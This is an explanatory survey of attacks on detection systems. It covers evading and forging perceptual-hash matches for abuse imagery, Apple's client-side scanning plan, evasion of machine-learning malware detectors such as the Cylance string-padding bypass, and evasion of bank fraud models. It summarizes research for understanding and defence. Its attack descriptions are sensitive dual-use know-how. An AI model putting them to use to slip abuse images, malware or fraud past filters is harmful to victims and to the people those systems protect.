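*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) describes three widely used hashes: Microsoft's PhotoDNA (1,152 bits), Meta's PDQ (256 bits) and Apple's NeuralHash (96 bits). PhotoDNA and PDQ use hand-written rules, while NeuralHash uses a neural network trained to produce similar codes for altered versions of the same picture.

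### Missed copies and false matches

A larger T catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates how many false matches PDQ would produce on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. The estimate assumes a database of 100,000 illegal images.

| Largest distance allowed (of 256 bits) | False matches per day | Share of all images |
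|---|---|---|
| 70 | about 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 | about 130 million | 3% |
| 90 | about 1.6 billion | 36% |

They also assumed that one image in 10,000 was illegal, or 450,000 a day. Even if the filter caught all of them, fewer than a third of its matches would be correct at a distance of 70, and about one in 290 at 85.

These rates are far higher than one would expect from the length of the code. If every bit were an independent coin flip, fewer than one in a trillion pairs of unrelated images would have codes that differ by 70 bits or fewer. Real photographs share features, such as a bright sky above darker ground, which makes their codes more alike.

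Faces are especially hard for perceptual hashes to tell apart. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed hashes for 202,599 celebrity photographs, including at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. They estimated that NeuralHash's 96 bits distinguished these faces only about as well as 31 independent bits would. They found no false matches in an equally large set of pictures without people.

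In a test at two distance thresholds recommended by earlier research, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the duplicates at the stricter threshold and falsely matched one pair of photographs. At the looser one, it missed 17.8% and produced 32 false matches. Microsoft, NCMEC and PhotoDNA's co-developer, Hany Farid, had set much higher requirements in 2008: detect at least 99% of known images and misclassify at most one image in 50 billion.

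PhotoDNA narrowly fails the second requirement if we count false matches per comparison, but fails it by much more if we count them per upload. The celebrity photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, and one of these matched falsely at the stricter distance, a rate of one in 20.5 billion comparisons. But a filter compares each upload with its entire database. At the same rate, a database of a million images would give one false match per 20,500 uploads, and one of 47.2 million, a size NCMEC has reported, would give one per 430. These estimates are very rough because they rest on a single pair of celebrity portraits.

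The share of missed duplicates is also debatable, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted some photographs with very similar poses as duplicates. A system designed to find copies of one photograph might reasonably treat those as different. The researchers had no access to abuse images, and they acknowledge that error rates on them may be lower.

### New images and classifiers

To detect prohibited pictures that nobody has listed yet, platforms use classifiers trained to recognize nudity, violence or abuse. Judging what a picture shows is difficult. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* notes that nobody has built a filter that reliably reports pornography without also flagging medical images, fine art or people in swimwear. People can also alter images so that a classifier misses prohibited ones or flags harmless ones.

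Generated imagery makes classifiers more important, because the hash of an identified picture can stop further copies of it but not the next new picture from the same generator. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 paper by the German research center CISPA on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), reports that image generators have made illegal pictures much easier to produce, and that removing children's pictures from the training data offers limited protection.

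If s is the share of prohibited uploads that are new, h the share of known images that hashing catches, and c the share of new images that the classifier catches, then

share caught = (1 − s) × h + s × c

Suppose hashing catches 90% of known prohibited images and a classifier catches 70% of new ones. If one in ten prohibited uploads is new, hashing catches 81% of all prohibited uploads and the classifier adds 7 percentage points. If six in ten are new, hashing catches 36% and the classifier adds 42 points.

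This change also creates more work for reviewers. With a hash match, a reviewer only has to confirm that the upload is the same picture as the listed image, which someone has already judged illegal. If a classifier flags a new image, the reviewer has to decide whether it is illegal.

### Evading a match and forging one

People evade a match by changing a listed image so that the filter no longer recognizes it. The image keeps circulating and harms the victim again, and nobody reports the person who shared it.

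An attacker can also forge a match by altering a harmless picture so that its code matches a listed one. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, warn that an attacker could send such pictures to innocent people to get them reported, or send so many that reviewers cannot keep up. A government could also spread altered political images and use the resulting matches to identify its critics. Forgery does not make money by getting content past the filter. It is more like the poisoning attack that made a spam filter flag legitimate mail, because false matches discredit the system.

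Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash with full knowledge of how it works, using ordinary photographs and a stand-in database of dog pictures. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) did the same for PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues assumed an attacker who had no inside knowledge and could make at most 5,000 queries per image.

| Study | Hash | Attacker's access | Successful evasion | Successful forgery |
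|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ and four others | Unlimited queries | over 99.9% | not tested |
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | Full knowledge | 98–100% | 90.8% |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Full knowledge | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Limited queries | up to 92% | 0% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | Limited queries | up to 28% | 0% |
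| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | Limited queries | up to 1% | 0% |

The studies define success differently. In their main test, Struppek and colleagues counted an evasion as successful if any of the 96 bits changed, which would not be enough to evade a filter that accepts near matches. But they also succeeded every time when they required half of the bits to change.

Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hashes are notably robust, and that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by ignoring limits on queries and on visible damage to the image. Their results support this for forgery and for PDQ, but not for PhotoDNA, where the best attack succeeded on 92 of 100 images. Adding random changes to the hash reduced that to 27.

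Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts an attacker gets. One earlier attack on PDQ succeeded 73% of the time but used up to eight million queries per image. No attacker could make that many test uploads to a platform that reports illegal images to the police, but one who can compute PDQ hashes privately has no such limit.

None of these studies examined images that real offenders had altered. They show what a capable attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

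Better hashes may help. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), a newer hash, DinoHash, recognized images after ordinary editing much more reliably than NeuralHash. As with music, reliability under ordinary editing is only weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense against such attacks. The system compares many slightly noisy versions of the two images and takes the majority verdict. It also makes a tiny change to the original before publication, so that later copies are harder to disguise. Across eight hashes, the average success rate of evasion fell from 98.6% to 11.8% for attackers with full knowledge, and from 20.6% to 1.3% for attackers without it. But a child-protection organization never controls an abuse image before its first release, so it could use only the noisy comparisons.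 These results are therefore more relevant to photographers and film studios.

### Scanning on users' devices

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company carrying it cannot check the images inside. Client-side scanning instead checks each image on the user's device before it is encrypted. Britain and the European Union have considered proposals for such scanning.

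In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to scan photographs being uploaded to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute each photograph's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. Apple could decrypt the matching images only after an account had a set number of them, initially 30, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. A server would then check those images with a second, independent hash, and an employee would look at any that still matched before Apple reported the user.

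Apple promised that fewer than one account in a trillion would be wrongly flagged in a year. The 30-match rule makes this plausible if false matches are rare and independent. If one innocent photograph in 10,000 matches by chance, someone with 20,000 photographs can expect two false matches, and the probability of reaching 30 is less than one in a trillion trillion. If the rate is one in 1,000, the same person can expect 20 false matches, and the probability of reaching 30 is about 2%. False matches may also not be independent, but come in clusters, because photographs in one person's library resemble each other.

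Critics objected that the plan would give attackers the hash function. Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, and they argue that attackers will always be able to study a model that runs on their own devices. Hal Abelson, Carmela Troncoso and other security researchers argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that people with such access can alter virtually any content to escape detection. They also noted that researchers had evaded hashes on servers with only limited queries, so keeping the function secret helps but is not a complete defense.

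After a leak, a company can hide the code better or replace the hash function, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests. But according to the same report, converting an existing database to a new hash may be impossible.

Apple intended the second hash to reject harmless images that someone had altered to match the list, according to its description quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork. A forger would have to fool this hash, which was not on the phone, and then a human reviewer. Educated Guesswork considers human review a fairly good protection against false police reports, but warns that it would work poorly if reviewers had to check a huge number of images.

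These checks do nothing against evasion, because an image that escapes the hash on the phone never reaches the server's checks. Supporters reply that many people share files exactly as they received them, and that even a hash experts can defeat will catch those copies. Facebook automatically removed four fifths of the known uploads of the Christchurch video, which gives this argument some support. The argument would weaken if easy evasion tools became common.

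Critics also fear that governments would add other material to the list. Apple's plan required at least two child-safety organizations under different governments to supply every hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). This protects against one government acting alone, but it doesn't stop governments from cooperating or from passing laws that change the rule. Users also cannot inspect the list.

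Apple withdrew the plan after the criticism. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed, and that Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results.

The dispute has since moved to courts and parliaments. In July 2026 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit against Apple over abuse images on iCloud and said that protecting children was up to lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). West Virginia's separate case against Apple will stay in state court, according to *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026).

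In Europe, an exemption from privacy law that let companies voluntarily scan messages expired in April 2026. On July 9, the European Parliament voted for a narrower version that excludes end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-Parlamentet er dybt uenige om online beskyttelse af børn* (2026) reports that the vote did not immediately restore companies' permission to scan.

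### Sellers and people who want no payment

Some distributors of illegal images sell access to them. Like spammers, they need customers and a way to collect money, so they may give up if filters remove their advertisements or a payment company closes their accounts.

Others share images for sexual gratification, to be accepted by a group, or to humiliate a former partner. Like propagandists, they have no income to lose. Making evasion take more work may discourage people who act on impulse, but probably not those who are determined.

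The expected loss from punishment, L in the profit formula, applies to both. A blocked spam message costs its sender a fraction of a cent, whereas a matched abuse image can lead to prison, since US companies must report such material to NCMEC. Even a weak filter can therefore be a serious risk to someone who shares many images. If each upload has a probability d of detection, the probability that the filter catches at least one of n uploads is

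1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is only 10%, someone who uploads 30 images has a 96% chance of at least one match. This assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be for someone with a reliable method of evasion.

The same risk gives distributors, whether or not they make money, a reason to move to services that do not scan. Better hashes do not help on those services, and neither does making evasion harder, which is why supporters of client-side scanning want images checked on the device.

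## Malware detectors

An antivirus product has to identify harmful programs, preferably before they do anything. Changing a few bytes in the wrong place may crash a program, whereas a song still plays with added noise. Attackers who alter malware to evade a detector therefore have to keep it working.

### Static and behavioural detection

Static detection examines a file without running it. A Windows program has a header that Windows uses to load it, sections of code and data, a list of the system functions it uses, and readable text such as error messages. Software turns these into features, which a classifier uses to score the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for testing malware classifiers, describes each Windows file with 2,568 numbers, including its size, how often each byte value occurs, and details of its digital signature. Some neural networks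 take the file's raw bytes instead.

Behavioral detection records what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which system functions it calls. A security company can run the program in a sandbox, which is an isolated computer, or monitor it on the customer's machine. A program that encrypts every document it finds is suspicious even if its file looks ordinary. But running a sandbox takes time and computing power, and monitoring on a customer's machine can only detect malware after it has started running.

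Both kinds of detector must produce very few false positives, because blocking a harmless program can stop people from working. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a false-positive rate below 0.1%. As with spam filters, keeping the rate this low requires a high threshold for flagging a program, which makes evasion easier.

### Changing a program without breaking it

Researchers can often calculate which of a file's features would have to change to lower its malware score, but producing a working program with those features is much harder. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the calculation a feature-space attack and producing a real file a problem-space attack. The distinction hardly matters for images, since anyone can set a pixel to any value, but there is no general way to work backwards from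 a list of features to a program that has them.

A real attack on a malware detector has to meet four conditions. The attacker needs a way to change the malware automatically, and the malware must still work afterwards. It should also look like a normal program to an analyst, and the changes must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that can never run.

Meeting these conditions usually alters other features too. If x stands for the original features, δ for the change the attacker wants and η for the side effects, then

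features of the altered program = x + δ + η

Suppose a detector blocks any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 4. The attacker adds two features common in harmless apps, worth −2.5 each, but the code for one of them needs a permission that adds 1.5. The app then scores 0.5 instead of the −1 that the two features alone would give, so the detector still blocks it.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around this problem on Android phones. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and trained two static laboratory classifiers. The first, DREBIN, is a linear classifier whose features are an app's components, such as its permissions. The second is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them.

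The attack assumed full knowledge of the classifier. It copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where the code would never run. The researchers estimated each piece's side effects in advance so they could choose pieces that lowered the score overall. Excluding apps on which the code-editing tool failed, the attack evaded both classifiers with every app, usually in less than two minutes per app.

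The altered apps installed and started normally on a simulated phone. The added code never ran, so it would have produced no behaviour that could change a behavioural detector's verdict, but the experiment did not include such a detector.

The attack had to add more features to get past the hardened classifier, but this took little extra effort because one piece of copied code can contain many features. The number of changed features is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort, just as the number of queries was in the phishing contest. Even when nobody was attacking, the hardened classifier detected only 69% of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, compared with 90% for the ordinary classifier.

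### PDF files and random edits

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) simulated attacks on classifiers that detect malicious PDFs. It used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and the classifiers relied on counts of about 100 keywords that mark the parts of a document. Adding a part to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts.

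Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier with its false positive rate fixed at 0.5%. An attacker who didn't know the classifier's weights could train a substitute on 100 files labeled by that classifier and do nearly as well.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. For most malicious files, small changes to the keyword counts hardly affected the score, so the researchers could not use it to choose which changes to make. The attack became far more effective when they also pushed the counts toward those of typical harmless files, which showed that the first method had missed evasions that existed.

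These were static laboratory classifiers with no behavioural layer. Biggio and colleagues changed keyword counts, and considered it straightforward to make PDFs to match.

Windows programs are more fragile. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues trained software to alter them by trial and error. ("PE" is the Windows program format.) The software could make up to ten edits to each file, chosen from a list that was supposed to leave the program's function intact. It earned a reward whenever a static laboratory classifier changed its verdict to "harmless", and it received only the verdict, not the classifier's score.

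After the software had made 50,000 practice edits, the researchers tested it on up to 200 new malware files of each type and compared its edits with random ones.

| Type of malware | Evasion with learned edits | Evasion with random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Learning added almost nothing. Even the gap for ransomware amounts to about six files, which could be chance.

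The researchers then ran ten of the altered files from the mixed collection, and only eight worked properly. Malware often uses the file format in unusual ways that the editing software did not always handle. If a fifth of all the evasive files were broken, the real success rate for that collection would be about 19% instead of 24%.

They also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. For the mixed collection, the median number of products that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after learned edits and to 16 after random ones. These scanners lack many of the protections in the full products, and some of the files may have been broken. Still, the scanners seem to have been sensitive to changes that nobody had designed to evade them.

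### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that they could evade CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product marketed as based on artificial intelligence. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product gave each file a score from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless), using a neural network that took in about 7,000 features and ran on the customer's computer. Anyone with a copy of the product could therefore take the model apart and test files in private.

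Skylight found that Cylance had added a list of exceptions, which could override the model's verdict for certain families of programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the model to treat such programs as harmless, and that the model might now give a better score to any file containing similar text. They added such text to a well-known hacking tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999 without changing what the tool did.

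The method closely resembles padding spam with innocent words. The same text worked on very different malware. Skylight reported that it worked on all ten of the leading malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. When Skylight ran altered files on machines where the product was active, no other part of the product stopped them.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the bypass was not universal. It said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed to other protections, such as memory defense and script control. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and describes the attacker's effort as low in either case. If each piece of malware had an independent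 50% chance of getting through, an attacker with three pieces would get at least one through seven times in eight.

BlackBerry changed the software to check for tampering with features, retrained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It updated its cloud-based scoring within three days of the disclosure. In September, Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and that Skylight had been unable to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use similar tricks on the remaining features.

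The case supports part of the bolder forecast, because Skylight exploited something the model had learned. But Skylight found the weakness by studying the product and making a good guess, without computing a perturbation. Neither BlackBerry nor the CERT Coordination Center reported that criminals had used the bypass.

### Three years of contests

Security companies held public malware evasion contests from 2019 to 2021. In the first, contestants had full access to three open-source models and had to get 50 malicious files past them without breaking the files, according to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) reports that several researchers found ways past all three models at once.

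All the contests used static models built for research or for the contest. A sandbox checked that the altered files still behaved like the originals, but it was not used to detect malware.

The organizers of the 2020 contest hid the details of two of the three models. About 60 people registered, and five got working malware past at least one model, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. For the last five days, a software error caused the system to accept files that crashed. When the organizers fixed the error, the apparent winner lost first place.

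The organizers also uploaded ten of the contest's files to VirusTotal in several versions.

| Version | Average share of products that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 79% |
| With meaningless data added | 65% |
| Winning contest entry | 62% |
| Packaged with ordinary archiving software | 53% |

The last method lowered detection the most and required no knowledge of machine learning. CUJO AI warns that VirusTotal is an imperfect way to compare products. A full product might still catch the malware when someone unpacks and runs it.

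Contestants in 2020 could also submit detectors. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, which combined several different classifiers with a "stateful" defense. Such a defense takes earlier submissions into account, so it can recognize a series of near-identical files as someone's experiments.

In 2021 the attackers faced six detectors that contestants had submitted. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best detectors, but the winning attacker achieved 196 of 300 possible evasions (50 files against six detectors), or 65%. The 0.2% figure includes every contestant's failed attempts against the best detectors, while the 65% figure covers only the winning team's final result against all six detectors, including the weaker ones. That team had a slight edge because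 it had built one of the six. The 65% figure is still closer to what matters in practice, because a criminal who can retry freely needs only one version that works.

The detectors were not necessarily usable, either. To qualify, each had to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless files in a hidden test set. *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* reports that when a team from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, submitted ordinary software such as Notepad and Paint, the winning detector flagged most of the clean files. Kaspersky suspected that contestants and organizers had used the same public dataset, in which case the hidden test would have rewarded detectors for recognizing familiar files.

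Kaspersky's team first used a substitute model to compute changes to the malware, but five of the six detectors still flagged the altered files. The team then studied which features mattered and made the malware resemble a clean Windows file. This earned about 180 points, enough for second place, but some of the altered files failed the sandbox check and the team finished sixth. The team concluded that simple changes requiring no knowledge of the model's design often still worked.

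### Kaspersky's test of its own method

Before the contest, Kaspersky had tested computed changes on a model much like one of its own (*How to confuse antimalware neural networks*, 2021). It trained a static neural network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With the threshold set to allow one false positive per 100,000 harmless files, the network detected about 60% of malware.

The attack calculated new feature values within limits meant to keep the program working. For example, it could add sections but not change existing ones. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack hid about 89% of the malicious files that the network had previously detected, which would cut its detection rate from 60% of malware to about 7%.

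Kaspersky also looked for one addition that would disguise any file, like the one Skylight had found for Cylance. The best one worked on only 17% of files, and choosing among several raised this to 25–30%. An attacker would therefore have to calculate a separate addition for most files.

Hiding the classifier did not help much. Many companies keep it on their own servers, while software on the customer's computer calculates a file's features and sends them in. Kaspersky simulated an attacker who could study that software and scan any number of files, but could not inspect the classifier. The attacker trained substitute models on the verdicts and attacked those. This worked about as well as attacking with full knowledge of the classifier, and sometimes better, though the calculation took more steps.

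The experiment involved only this one network. Kaspersky's products also use behavioural detection, statistics from the cloud, hand-written rules and human analysts. The company says that fooling one model would not by itself get malware past the products, but it did not test that claim in this experiment.

### Malware that every scanner missed

EMBER2024 lets researchers measure how well classifiers detect malware that evaded real scanners. Joyce and colleagues gathered 3.2 million files that were first uploaded to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The files include Windows, Android and Linux programs and PDFs. A "challenge" set within them contains 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, but at least five flagged when VirusTotal scanned the files again a month or more later.

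The researchers trained a standard static classifier on the first year of files and tested it on files from the next twelve weeks. It detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They also calculated its average precision, which averages precision as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more malware. A perfect score is 1.

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Average precision |
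|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.90 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.57 |

Each test used the same 303,000 harmless files. Precision falls when malware is rarer, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. But files from new families were even rarer than the challenge files, and the classifier still did much better on them. Rarity and novelty therefore can't fully explain the poor result on the challenge set.

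Joyce and colleagues selected those 6,315 files because scanners had missed them, but did not investigate how each one had escaped, so we can't conclude that the people who wrote them had attacked a learned model. Some may have used packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs and which criminals can buy as a service. We also can't use the set to estimate how common such files are, since the researchers collected as many as they could.

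Language models that rewrite code could give attackers more options, because they can restructure a program instead of only adding to it. However, the attacker would have to run each version to check that it still works. If a rewritten program still encrypts the victim's documents, a behavioural detector can use that as evidence.

### Defenses and their costs

The most direct defense is adversarial training, which adds evasive files to the training data. Anderson and colleagues retrained their classifier on 1,543 altered ransomware files, and the success rate of the same attack fell from 12% to 8%. The difference is about eight files, so it may be partly luck. They also found that their editing software left recognizable traces, so a classifier trained on such files may learn to detect the software instead of the malware. It could then flag harmless programs edited with the same software.

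Kaspersky tried a less demanding variant, adding random sections and text features to files during training, but this did not protect the network. Another method scored each file several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, because altered files tended to give less consistent scores. It caught half the altered malware but flagged about 10% of unaltered malware as altered. If harmless files gave similar results, the false positive rate would be 10,000 times Kaspersky's limit.

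A defender can also use a monotonic model, in which extra content can raise a file's suspicion score but never lower it, so padding malware with harmless text or code doesn't help it evade detection. The drawback is that the model can't lower a program's score for signs that it is legitimate. Suppose a harmless installer scores 4 for suspicious functions and −3 for signs of ordinary commercial software, a total of 1, while a piece of malware with no such signs scores 3. A threshold of 2 separates them. Without the negative weight, the installer scores 4, so any threshold that lets it through also lets the malware through.

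Monotonic models also do nothing against an attacker who hides suspicious content instead of adding innocent content. Features that the malware needs in order to work are better evidence, because the attacker cannot simply delete them. But harmless programs often need the same functions. Backup software, for example, also reads and encrypts many documents.

Moving the checks to the cloud lets a company update its model immediately and notice repeated trials, but Kaspersky's experiment suggests that this isn't enough if attackers can still study how the features work. Sending the whole file to the company would hide more from attackers, but Kaspersky says legal restrictions and the amount of data make it impractical to do this for every file.

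Behavioral monitoring makes most of the edits in these studies useless, because added text and code that never runs don't change what a program does. But attackers can also add needless actions. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ishai Rosenberg and others inserted unnecessary system calls into malware to mislead a classifier that analyzed sequences of calls. They developed the changes on a substitute model, and all of the changes evaded the original classifier. A defender could ignore calls that have no effect, but would first have to identify them.

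## Fraud detection in payments, accounts and advertising

A thief with a stolen card can choose what to buy, how much to spend and when, even though a card payment contains no text or images to alter. A bank or shop has to judge from those choices and a few facts about the card whether the real cardholder is paying.

### From a payment to a score

The filter starts with the payment's own features, such as the amount, merchant, time, device and country. It combines these with the customer's earlier payments to calculate aggregated features, including how often somebody has used the card in the past hour, how far the amount is from the customer's average, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before.

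*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tries to buy $500 shoes at 3 a.m. on a Monday. At Amazon, where the three researchers work, several models can each give such an order a risk score. Their system merges the scores and either passes the order or sends it to a human investigator. There are only so many investigators, so the system has to select the orders most worth their time.

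Where a seller must simply accept or refuse, the threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the estimated probability of fraud, A the loss if a fraudulent order goes through, and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing is cheaper when

p × A > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (A + C)

If the seller would lose the full $500 to a thief, and refusing the real Smith would cost $50 in profit and goodwill, the seller loses less on average by refusing the order whenever the probability of fraud is above 9%. Fraud filters therefore often act on scores far below 50%.

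A seller finds out late whether it was right to accept a payment, because the cardholder has to notice the payment and dispute it before the bank reverses it (a chargeback). *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study involving the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, points out that fraudsters adapt before chargebacks arrive to label their payments as fraud, and that a short burst of fraud can cause losses before the company retrains its model. If a gang makes 200 payments a day with a new trick and the first disputes arrive after 20 days, it will have made 4,000 payments before the model has a single labeled example of the trick. Refused payments produce no chargebacks, so the seller may never learn which of them came from honest customers.

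Chargebacks can also be wrong, because some customers dispute payments they really made. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, predicts that such disputes will become the main form of fraud by agents' owners wherever chargebacks exist. A customer can claim that the agent bought something without permission, and there is currently no record of what the customer told it to do.

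### What a fraudster can change and see

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a payment into three groups. Fraudsters control some features, such as the amount, and know but cannot change others, such as the card's brand. The third group, the past use of the card and of the merchant's terminal, is usually hidden from them. They could learn a customer's history by putting malware on the customer's device, but that is much harder than stealing or copying a card.

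The fraudster also has no safe way to practice. In most black-box studies, the attacker sends test queries first and attacks later. Here every query is a real attempt at fraud, the only answer is approval or refusal, and a refusal may cost the card. If each payment passes with probability q and the bank blocks the card at the first refusal, the expected number of successful payments per card is

q / (1 − q)

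At a pass rate of 50%, a stolen card yields an average of one successful payment before one is blocked. At 90% it yields nine, and at 97% about 32. A card thief's gains therefore rise faster than the pass rate, while a spammer's income rises only in proportion to it. These figures assume that each payment has an independent chance of passing, and they ignore credit limits and cardholders who notice the theft, so they overstate the gain at high pass rates.

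Nobody looks at most payments, which gives fraudsters an advantage over people who alter images or web pages. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a fraudulent payment does not have to look natural to a person. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, assume that it does, because many companies have staff who inspect risky transactions. Their attack therefore avoids the fields that a person is most likely to check. The disagreement matters only for payments that the model flags for an investigator.

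### Six detectors and one bank's customers

The most detailed of these studies, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), used two sets of real online banking transactions from the same banking group, each covering more than 50,000 customers. The data contained no fraud, so the researchers added synthetic fraud designed with banking experts. They trained six detectors on transactions from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them with payments in February.

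The simulated attacker knew nothing about the detectors but had an older set of the bank's transactions and a month of each victim's history. The attacker could also send money from the victim's account. The attacker trained a substitute model on the old data and made only payments that this model classified as legitimate. The attacker could choose the amount and timing of each payment, but the money always had to go to a new recipient.

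The table compares a plan to make 20 payments of €2,500 per victim with a plan to make five of €15,000. An "attack" is the whole series of payments from one victim's account.

| Detector | €2,500: payments passed | €2,500: attacks detected | €15,000: payments passed | €15,000: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
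| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Banksealer (the bank's own system) | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

The two worst detectors were already weak before the attack. Logistic regression had caught 46% of ordinary synthetic fraud. Banksealer had caught 12%, partly because the researchers could not tune it as they had tuned the others. The random forest had caught 96%, so the attack did far more damage to it, although it still detected most of the attackers.

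A thief who gets most payments through can still fail, because one flagged payment may expose the whole series. This favors a few large payments over many small ones. In a simulation against the random forest detector, thieves stole about €8.1 million from 320 victims with the €15,000 plan and €650,000 from 80 victims with the €2,500 plan.

Surprisingly, an attacker who knew neither the detector's training data nor its method of calculating features did about as well as one who knew either. Only complete knowledge changed the result, because the attacker could test every payment on an exact copy of the detector and was never caught. But with €15,000 payments against the random forest, this attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the attacker who knew nothing, because the copy rejected so many payments.

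Carminati and colleagues consider the attack difficult to carry out in practice. Banks guard their transaction data closely, and the attacker also needs malware or phishing to get each victim's history and account access. Both datasets came from one bank, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on another bank's customers would work as well. The earlier *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018), which used data from one of Italy's largest banks, also found it feasible to disguise fraud as normal customer behavior.

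Poisoning the detector's training data looks even harder. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) argues that even many fraudsters working together could hardly add enough transactions to influence a model trained on a payment system's enormous volume. Carminati and colleagues leave open the possibility that undetected fraud gradually teaches the model to accept more fraud, because many banks retrain on payments they have classified as legitimate. They did not test this.

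### From the laboratory to a live system

Experiments on tables of data often report near-perfect evasion. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a model's decisions and often succeeds more than 95% of the time, including against models that approve credit card applications. These success rates depend heavily on which columns the attacker is allowed to change.

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers trained on a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Computed changes to the payments reduced the share of fraud caught by a logistic regression model from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered payments that evaded this model, 34 also evaded a random forest.

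But nobody could make those changes at a checkout. To protect customers' privacy, the dataset's publishers had replaced most of the original features with 28 abstract numbers, each combining several features. The attack changed all 28 numbers directly, by about 2.2 units each, and in the published example it lowered the purchase amount by only $2.20 or its equivalent. As with malware, there may be no real purchase that has all the new features at once.

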